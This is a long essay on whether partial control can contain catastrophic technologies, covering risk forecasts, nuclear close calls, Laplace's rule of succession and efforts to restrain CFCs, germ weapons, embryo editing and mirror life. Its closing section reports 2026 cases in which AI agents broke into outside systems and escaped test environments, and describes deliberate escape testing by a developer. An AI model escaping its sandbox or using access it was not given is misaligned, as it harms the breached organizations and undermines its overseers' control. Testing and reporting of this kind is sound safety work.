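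Researchers cannot calculate the chance of a much larger accident directly from data on past ones, so they have asked people to estimate it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's potential, at one in six over the next century. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war at one in a thousand. Ord, a philosopher, offered these judgments as rough orders of magnitude.

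In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected estimates from 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and the organizers paid them for both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which is fairly close to Bostrom's threshold.

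In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 per cent. When the question specified that humans' inability to control AI would be the cause, the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely, and differences of this size may be due as much to the wording of the questions as to real differences in risk.

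| Forecast | Event | Period | Median or single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 17% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | A tenth of humanity dies | By 2100 | 9% |
| Tournament, experts | A tenth of humanity dies | By 2100 | 20% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament, experts | Extinction | By 2100 | 6% |
| AI researchers | Extinction or similar, from AI | No deadline | 5% or 10% |

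Months of discussion did little to bring the tournament's superforecasters and experts closer to agreement. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, which is some reason to distrust low estimates that depend on slow progress. Their record on shorter-term questions does not settle which group is right, however, because predicting a mathematics result is very different from predicting the end of civilization.

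If the risk were the same every year, the tournament superforecasters' estimates would imply about a 0.12 per cent annual chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the experts' estimates about 0.29 per cent. At those rates, the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for 1,000 years would be about 30 per cent and 6 per cent respectively. But few forecasters expect the risk to stay constant, and forecasts that end in 2100 cannot show whether the risk will fall fast enough afterwards.

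Few surveys ask how the risk would change if collective control were stronger or weaker. Most estimates combine all the ways the world might respond. Ord, for example, assumed that humanity would start to take the risks more seriously, and suggested that the total risk would be nearer one in three if it did not. Two people who both estimate the risk at 10 per cent may therefore disagree about partial control, because one expects it to continue safely while the other expects much stronger control to arrive in time.

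For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problems. With mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models, the estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent. Over fifty years, those annual rates would mean a 14, 53 and 18 per cent chance, respectively, of at least one such epidemic.

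These answers suggest that moderate measures could remove most of the added danger without a central authority or universal surveillance. But the event is thousands of times smaller than Bostrom's threshold, and measures that prevent most such epidemics might still fail to stop the rare attacker who could cause a much worse one.

### Where the disagreement lies

Only some people who fear catastrophe do so because they think technology is outrunning control. In *Why They Disagree*, a revision of a 2025 study, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to extract the reasoning of guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI. In 11 lines of argument, from ten speakers, the reason was that technology in general grows faster than human wisdom and oversight, so powerful tools reach people who cannot or will not use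 them safely. In another nine, the reason was similar but concerned AI alone. The most common reason, found in 14 lines of argument, was that a very capable AI would pursue goals that leave no room for humans.

About one pessimistic argument in ten resembles the case against partial control, or nearly one in five if the narrower version is included. These figures come from guests on one podcast, who are not a sample of experts, and an argument's popularity is not evidence that it is true.

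Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and identified the source of each disagreement. About 40 per cent of the disagreements came from claims about cause and effect, and 26 per cent came from forecasts. Only 19 per cent came from claims about present facts, half of what would be expected from the share of factual claims in the arguments. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe. Yampolskiy could be right about the next breakthrough even if LeCun is right about every one so far.

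## Nuclear weapons since 1945

Nuclear weapons are the longest test of partial control so far. No country has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in 1945, and no world government has formed. Many of the people who first thought about the bomb expected either nuclear war or a world government fairly soon.

### Unite or perish

Bertrand Russell's most exact forecast, in *Unpopular Essays* (1950), was that unless something quite unforeseeable happened, one of three things would occur before the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly on all major weapons. This forecast resembles the case against partial control, but adds a deadline. None of the three had happened when the century ended.

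In The Atlantic in November 1945, Albert Einstein said that war was certain as long as powerful sovereign nations existed, though he could not say when it would come. He thought an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity without destroying civilization. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and entrust it with the secret of the bomb.

Einstein also contributed to *One World or None* (1946), a book by scientists that stated the choice in its title. In one chapter, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that several other countries could build a bomb in about five years. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, a little over three years after the book came out. Another chapter argued that no defence against atomic attack was possible, and no country has yet built one that could stop a large attack. These scientists judged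 the technology fairly well, but they did not foresee that rival states could hold such weapons for decades without using them.

In June 1946 the US delegate, Bernard Baruch, asked the United Nations to create an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Under his plan, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Each side would have accepted some kind of ban if the other had taken the first risk. A UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council blocked it.

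By 1955 von Neumann had given up on such a general solution. He expected the crisis to develop "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980, but thought it presumptuous to say whether war would come. He also saw little chance of a "purely passive equilibrium" between the superpowers. The danger grew as the world's stockpile rose from fewer than 3,000 warheads in 1955 to more than 50,000 in 1980. Some kind of equilibrium still held, though both sides worked hard and spent heavily to maintain it.

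Many people at the start of the nuclear age feared that without a ban or international control, nuclear war would soon follow (Avey 2023). Instead, even conventional war between nuclear-armed states has been extremely rare.

### The controls that emerged

The first large change came in 1960, when the United States began to send nuclear missiles to sea on submarines. The Soviet Union later did the same, and this removed much of the incentive to strike first. Following the political scientist Robert Jervis, the think tank Defense Priorities describes the result as a world in which nuclear war is always possible but unlikely, because everyone expects it to be terrible. It adds that governments have come to see using nuclear weapons as a taboo that nobody wants to be the first to break.

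Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than President Kennedy feared in March 1963, when he thought there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were about six in 1970, counting Israel, and India exploded its first device in 1974. South Africa later built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only one reason for this, since some states never wanted the bomb and others relied on American protection.

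Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme while they were visiting the sites it had declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency responded by adopting the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it.

Test bans also came gradually. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they kept testing underground. A complete ban opened for signature in 1996 and has never come into force. Even so, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025. In February 2026 an American diplomat accused China of testing in secret, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

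Limits on the superpowers' arsenals began with the SALT I agreement in 1972. The 1987 INF Treaty eliminated a category of missiles, and START I in 1991 required large cuts in long-range weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026, 83 per cent below the peak.

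That fall now comes from dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles, the weapons available for use, grew by about 130 warheads in a year to 9,745. About 4,012 of these were deployed, and SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 were on missiles kept on high alert.

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, but its protections weakened well before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though both countries said they still kept to the numerical limits. Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020, but China refused.

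*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that talks on a replacement for New START had still not begun in late September. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Reagan and Gorbachev made the same declaration in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 declaration with helping to create the conditions for the treaties of 1987 and 1991. The new declaration may also lead to treaties, but it replaces none of New START's limits.

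### Close calls

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues for the London institute Chatham House, describes 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when they think someone nearly used nuclear weapons. Two of the most alarming came within about a day of each other, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

In the Atlantic, American forces dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The United States had warned the Soviet government in advance, but nobody had told the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky. He could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have started. His submarine had nuclear torpedoes about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to an officer on board, Savitsky said they would attack and die rather than disgrace the navy. A launch needed the agreement of three senior officers, and one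 of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders. On the squadron's other three submarines, two officers could have authorized a launch.

Meanwhile, the American pilot Charles Maultsby was flying a U-2 spy plane near the North Pole to collect air samples from a Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights made it hard for him to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters pursued him for 300 miles. Two American interceptors took off from Alaska to bring him home, carrying nuclear missiles because their command was on alert. As the political scientist Scott Sagan explains in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), only the interceptor pilots' own discipline could then stop them from firing the missiles. Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided out of Soviet airspace. Khrushchev later pointed out to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken his plane for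 a nuclear bomber.

On 9 November 1979, the computers of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. A technician had put a training tape into a working computer. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate. Lewis and colleagues credit a radar system rather than satellites. In both accounts, a source of information without the same fault exposed the error.

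A failed computer chip caused the next false alarm less than seven months later, on 3 June 1980. A general telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telling President Carter when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected any missiles.

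### How close they came

The dispute over these cases is mostly about what would have happened next. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to pass the warning up immediately, but he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported the warning as a false alarm. People often say that Petrov saved the world, but Lewis and colleagues allow that someone above him might have reached the same conclusion.

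Six weeks later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet leaders already feared that the West might use an exercise to hide a real attack. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) describes declassified evidence that Soviet forces loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft in Eastern Europe. American commanders would ordinarily have responded with preparations of their own, but an intelligence officer, Leonard Perroots, advised against it. Some historians think the danger has been greatly exaggerated. Fraise and colleagues reviewed the dispute in *Able Archer* (2023) and concluded that researchers need more evidence to say how close the exercise came to starting a war.

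Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On the Brink"—Really?*, goes further and argues that no incident since 1945 came close to nuclear war. Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, says the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of one. The details of even that crisis are uncertain. Savitsky's words, for example, come from one officer's recollections, published forty years later.

Another case from 1962 could support either side. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a telephone signal to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. His handlers received it in November, after the Soviet authorities had arrested him. The British handler in Moscow, Gervase Cowell, guessed what had happened and disobeyed his instructions by not reporting the call. The American handler did report it, and his superiors checked before they acted. Cowell's disobedience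 looks like luck, but the American side also avoided disaster while following the rules.

The number of close calls is little help in estimating the risk of nuclear use unless we know how dangerous each one was. If each of the 13 had a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance that at least one would do so was about 12 per cent. If each had a 5 per cent chance, it was about 49 per cent. None did, but that is good evidence only against an average chance above about 21 per cent. The list is also probably incomplete. It has no cases from China or North Korea, and Lewis and colleagues warn that this may be due more to secrecy than to a better safety record.

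### What 81 quiet years can show

The quiet years can also give an estimate of risk without any judgment about particular incidents. Suppose that the annual hazard of nuclear war has stayed the same since 1945, and that before looking at the record we consider every hazard from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. After n years without a nuclear war, the chance of one in the next year is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

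This is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century. For 81 years, it gives 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent.

This estimate depends on the starting assumption, or prior, because there is so little data. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to hazards near 0 and 100 per cent, yields about 0.6 per cent, roughly half as much.

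We can estimate an upper limit on the hazard without choosing a starting assumption. If the annual hazard is a constant h, the chance of 81 quiet years is (1 − h)^81. This chance is below 5 per cent when h is above about 3.6 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the record alone rules out only hazards above that.

| Steady annual hazard | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of 1,000 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
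| 0.1% | 92% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 44% | under 0.01% |
| 2% | 19% | under 0.01% |
| 3.6% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |

The record is enough to reject the most urgent warnings. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some bombs would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. If "certain" means a 95 per cent chance, the annual risk would have been about 26 per cent, yet this has not happened in the 66 years since. However, his warning was conditional on the arms race continuing, and governments did restrict it somewhat.

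But the record barely helps distinguish a hazard of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one. Yet over 1,000 years the two hazards lead to very different odds.

The risk of nuclear war has probably not been steady. In *The Danger of False Peril*, Stigler (2016) reports that Kennedy thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was "between one in three and even", and asks how serious the threat really was. If Kennedy's lower figure was right and the war would have been nuclear, that crisis alone carried as much risk as 81 years at 0.5 per cent a year. The average risk over the whole period would then be a poor estimate of the risk in an ordinary year or in the next crisis.

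A nuclear war would also not necessarily devastate civilization. Stigler mentions estimates that a war between the superpowers could have killed more than 200 million people. That was about 6 per cent of the world's population in 1962, well below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent for devastation. Famine could raise the toll greatly. Xia and colleagues (2022) calculated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, but other researchers expect much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere. Depending on who is right, the hazard of devastation may be close to the hazard of a large nuclear war or far below it.

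### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that the past also looks safer than it was because nobody can look back on a catastrophe that left no survivors. Suppose a catastrophe had a 50 per cent chance of happening and humanity had a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 would have no catastrophe, 45 would have a catastrophe with no survivors, and 5 would have a catastrophe with survivors. Only 5 of the 55 inhabited worlds, or 9 per cent, would have a catastrophe in their history, although the true chance was 50 per cent.

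The philosopher John Leslie's firing-squad story suggests an objection. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, people alive after 81 years with nuclear weapons may have some reason to lower their estimate of the danger. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the anthropic shadow biases estimates of risk from the historical record.

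The dispute matters most for catastrophes that kill everyone, and a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors. Suppose we should reason as if we were a random person among all those who might be looking back today. If a past nuclear war would have left 90 per cent as many people alive today, the record favours a hazard of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by 2.0 to one, compared with 2.1 to one if we ignore the shadow. If a war would have left 10 per cent as many, the advantage falls to 1.1 to one. If it would have left nobody, then on this reasoning the years without a nuclear war are no evidence for either hazard.

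The political scientist Andrew Bennett counts 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorized detonation. None of them became a nuclear explosion, and no country has fired a nuclear weapon at an enemy since 1945. The anthropic shadow cannot explain either fact, because a single nuclear explosion would have left nearly everyone alive to remember it. Both facts are modest evidence that the controls work, although an accidental explosion and a full-scale war may have different causes.

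### Adaptation or luck

On one reading of this record, partial control worked because governments learned from their failures. The Cuban missile crisis led to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow in 1963, and NORAD changed its standards of evidence after the 1979 alarm. Iraq's secret programme led to stronger inspections. Nine of the 13 cases that Lewis and colleagues describe date from the 22 years up to 1983, and only four from the following three decades. The danger may have fallen, but governments may also not have released the documents on more recent incidents.

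On the second reading, the world was lucky. Lewis and colleagues stress that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol, which nobody can count on in the next crisis. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous. Leaders who credit past escapes to good management may take greater risks later. But I would not attribute all of the disobedience to chance. If most officers hesitate before starting a nuclear war, that hesitation is a fairly reliable safeguard, even though no one designed it. It works only while they have time to hesitate and someone is free to refuse.

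The world was also lucky that the materials for nuclear weapons are hard to produce. About four-fifths of the cost of the Manhattan Project went to the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. In the 1960s the US government asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and they produced a workable design in under three years. Knowledge has therefore not been the main obstacle for a long time. If bombs had been as easy to make as the ones in Bostrom's thought experiment, no treaty among states could have contained them.

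This second kind of luck is more durable, because fissile material remains hard to make from year to year, while a future crisis may not involve someone like Arkhipov. Making fissile material could still become easier, however. From the 1980s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and better enrichment methods could make secret plants smaller and harder to find.

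The controls also depend on fissile material being hard to make, because inspectors rely on that difficulty. But the difficulty does not explain why most states able to build bombs have not done so. Treaties, alliances and inspections probably explain a good part of this restraint.

The case for adaptation is therefore strongest on the spread of nuclear weapons and weaker on accidents and crises, where much depended on a few people's judgment. It has also weakened since inspections under New START stopped, because this showed that governments can let controls they built after one crisis lapse before the next.

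## Attempts to restrain other technologies

Fissile material is so hard to make that we can learn little from the nuclear record about restraining cheaper technologies. Governments and scientists have also tried to restrain several technologies that don't need it, namely ozone-destroying chemicals, biological weapons, gene splicing, embryo editing, mirror-image bacteria and advanced AI. We can compare these attempts by asking how many people, firms or states could break the restraint, what they would gain by breaking it, whether others could see them do it, whether they had a substitute for what they gave up, and how long the restraint lasted.

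### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it came into force in 1989.

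The Montreal Protocol at first required members only to halve their production of the main CFCs over about a decade. Members tightened the terms as the evidence grew, agreeing in 1990 to end production by 2000 and in 1992 to bring the deadline forward to 1996 for rich countries. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money from a common fund to help them comply. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

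The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), published by the World Meteorological Organization and other agencies, reports that members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. The atmosphere responds much more slowly because some CFCs last for about a century. Chlorine from these substances in the lower atmosphere fell by only about 12 per cent from its 1993 peak to 2020. The assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which production had instead kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that it lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

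Few countries had much reason to cheat on the Montreal Protocol. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites a US government estimate that the country would gain about $1.3 trillion by cutting its own CFC production even if nobody else did, at a cost of $21 billion. In the repeated game described earlier, the United States therefore had no temptation to defect. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes.

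Some factories broke the ban on CFCs. Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

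The breach took about six years to discover. That was soon enough for the ozone layer, because the harm depends on total emissions, so a few illegal factories could delay recovery but not prevent it. For many other dangers, six years would be far too long.

### Weapons made from germs

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. Members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or build weapons to deliver them. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

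The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for administering the treaty, cheated from the start. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (2012) describe how it expanded its work after signing, in a program involving tens of thousands of people, and used a nominally civilian organization, Biopreparat, to apply new genetic methods to weapons.

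In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak within a year but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Matthew Meselson and colleagues (1994) then confirmed this by mapping the victims, most of whom had lived or worked in a narrow strip that lay downwind of the plant on a single day.

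Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme, but Western inspectors never gained access to Russia's military laboratories. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than nuclear weapons, because a fermenter that makes vaccines can make anthrax.

The convention did not fail completely. Most members appear to have complied, and nobody is known to have used germs to cause mass deaths in war since 1975. But many members gave up little. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attack and germ weapons might help poorer countries more. States that wanted the weapons were harder to restrain. South Africa also pursued them secretly in the 1980s, as two biologists mention in the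 magazine Think Global Health.

Small groups have also attempted biological attacks. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill, and in 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax over part of Tokyo. No treaty stopped either group. These attacks killed nobody because the groups chose a weak agent or made mistakes, but a later group might choose a deadlier agent and avoid such mistakes.

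### The Asilomar pause

While the Soviet government was building Biopreparat, biologists elsewhere were worrying about accidents. They had learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different species, and some feared that bacteria carrying new genes might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the group.

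About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with a set of precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For many experiments, researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

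The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months, and historians know of no serious violation. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most depended on the same funders and journals, so a scientist who broke the pause would have risked a career for a lead of a few months. Compliance with the later rules was imperfect. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco admitted that they had cloned the rat insulin gene in a carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the material, and they repeated the work with an approved carrier.

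Asilomar is evidence that researchers will accept a short delay when they expect to resume. It is weaker evidence that scientists can control a dangerous technology, though it is often cited as an example, because the danger turned out to be much smaller than its organizers feared. The organizers also left biological weapons off the agenda, and their agreement could not have bound Soviet weapons scientists, who were using the same methods in secret.

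### Edited embryos

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such changes much easier. In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. No worldwide treaty enforced this. China had guidelines against starting such pregnancies, but no specific criminal penalty.

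In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A third edited child was born the following year. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5, but neither twin had the exact mutation known to give resistance. The medical benefit was doubtful in any case, because the twins' father was the parent with HIV and clinics could already prevent him from passing it on by washing his sperm.

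Several American scientists knew about He's plans or about the pregnancy and could have raised the alarm. Some objected privately, but none stopped him. He said he wanted to help families and expected the world to come to accept what he had done. Because his motives were not destructive and hundreds of other researchers could have done the same, this is a fairly clear case of the unilateralist's curse.

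After the births, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) examined the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, while none explicitly permitted it. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he planned to implant edited embryos, but the health ministry called this premature, and no birth is known to have followed.

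Nobody has confirmed another such birth. Embryo testing already lets most couples at risk avoid passing on an inherited disease, so few people need the forbidden technique. Restraint still failed within three years of the summit, but the harm stayed small because editing one embryo affects one family. If He Jiankui had been working on a contagious organism, a prison sentence a year later would have come too late to protect anyone.

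### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, so the attempt to prevent mirror bacteria is unusual in starting before the technology exists.

Researchers were slow to see the danger of mirror cells. In 2018 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop for 80 or 90 specialists in synthetic cells. One of them, John Glass, recalls in DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that none of them thought making a mirror cell was a bad idea. The next year, the foundation awarded two grants for designing and building mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

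In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, argued that nobody should create them. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), explains that immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could feed on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis uncertain and invited others to find mistakes in it.

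Asilomar's method would not work well for mirror bacteria. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to survive without it, and someone could fairly easily remove this safeguard. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could spread them through every ecosystem. Adamala and colleagues therefore want to ban research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggest monitoring purchases of the ingredients.

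Little would be lost under this ban, because the most plausible benefit of mirror life is cheaper production of mirror molecules for drugs, and chemists can make those without a living cell. Many researchers seem to agree. Nearly 100 scientists, funders and policymakers signed a statement against mirror life after another meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Two of the scientists who wrote the 2024 warning said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

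Researchers disagree more about how far work leading toward a mirror bacterium should go. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) questions whether the concern about mirror life justifies halting the wider field. Smithsonian Magazine reports that his laboratory in China is trying to build a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, and that he thinks mirror enzymes might break down plastics. A working mirror ribosome could help drug makers, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Von Neumann's objection that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together has some force for the ribosome, but much less for the finished bacterium.

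It is harder to restrain those who do not agree. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, suggest that a scientist or government might create mirror life anyway because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the organism, or mistake it for a usable weapon. There would be few reliable signs of this in advance. The National Academies workshop proceedings *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) list the detection of mirror organisms as an open technical question.

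Retaliation, which sustains cooperation in the repeated game, makes no sense here either, because a state cannot usefully punish a rival for making mirror bacteria by making its own. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to commit to never creating mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying, and to win China's cooperation through shared research on the risks. They warn that secrecy, or an agreement among allies alone, could start the race it was meant to prevent.

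At present, the difficulty of making mirror bacteria provides most of the protection against them, and today's agreement has not yet had to restrain anyone able to make one. DeMarco reports that researchers estimate creating a mirror microbe would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. But the UN's scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that further progress could lower the cost and enable a wider range of actors to try, according to BBC Science Focus. If the cost halved every five years, it would be about $31 million after 20 years and $8 million after 30.

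### AI developers in 2026

AI companies have much more to lose from restraint than biologists who give up mirror bacteria. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and each expects to earn a great deal by staying ahead. In 2026 some of them nevertheless stopped work briefly after their systems reached outside computers without authorization.

The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

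OpenAI announced in August that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to escape their test environments. The agents succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which the company says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause lasted about a twelfth of the time METR estimates it takes for the length of task that AI can complete to double.

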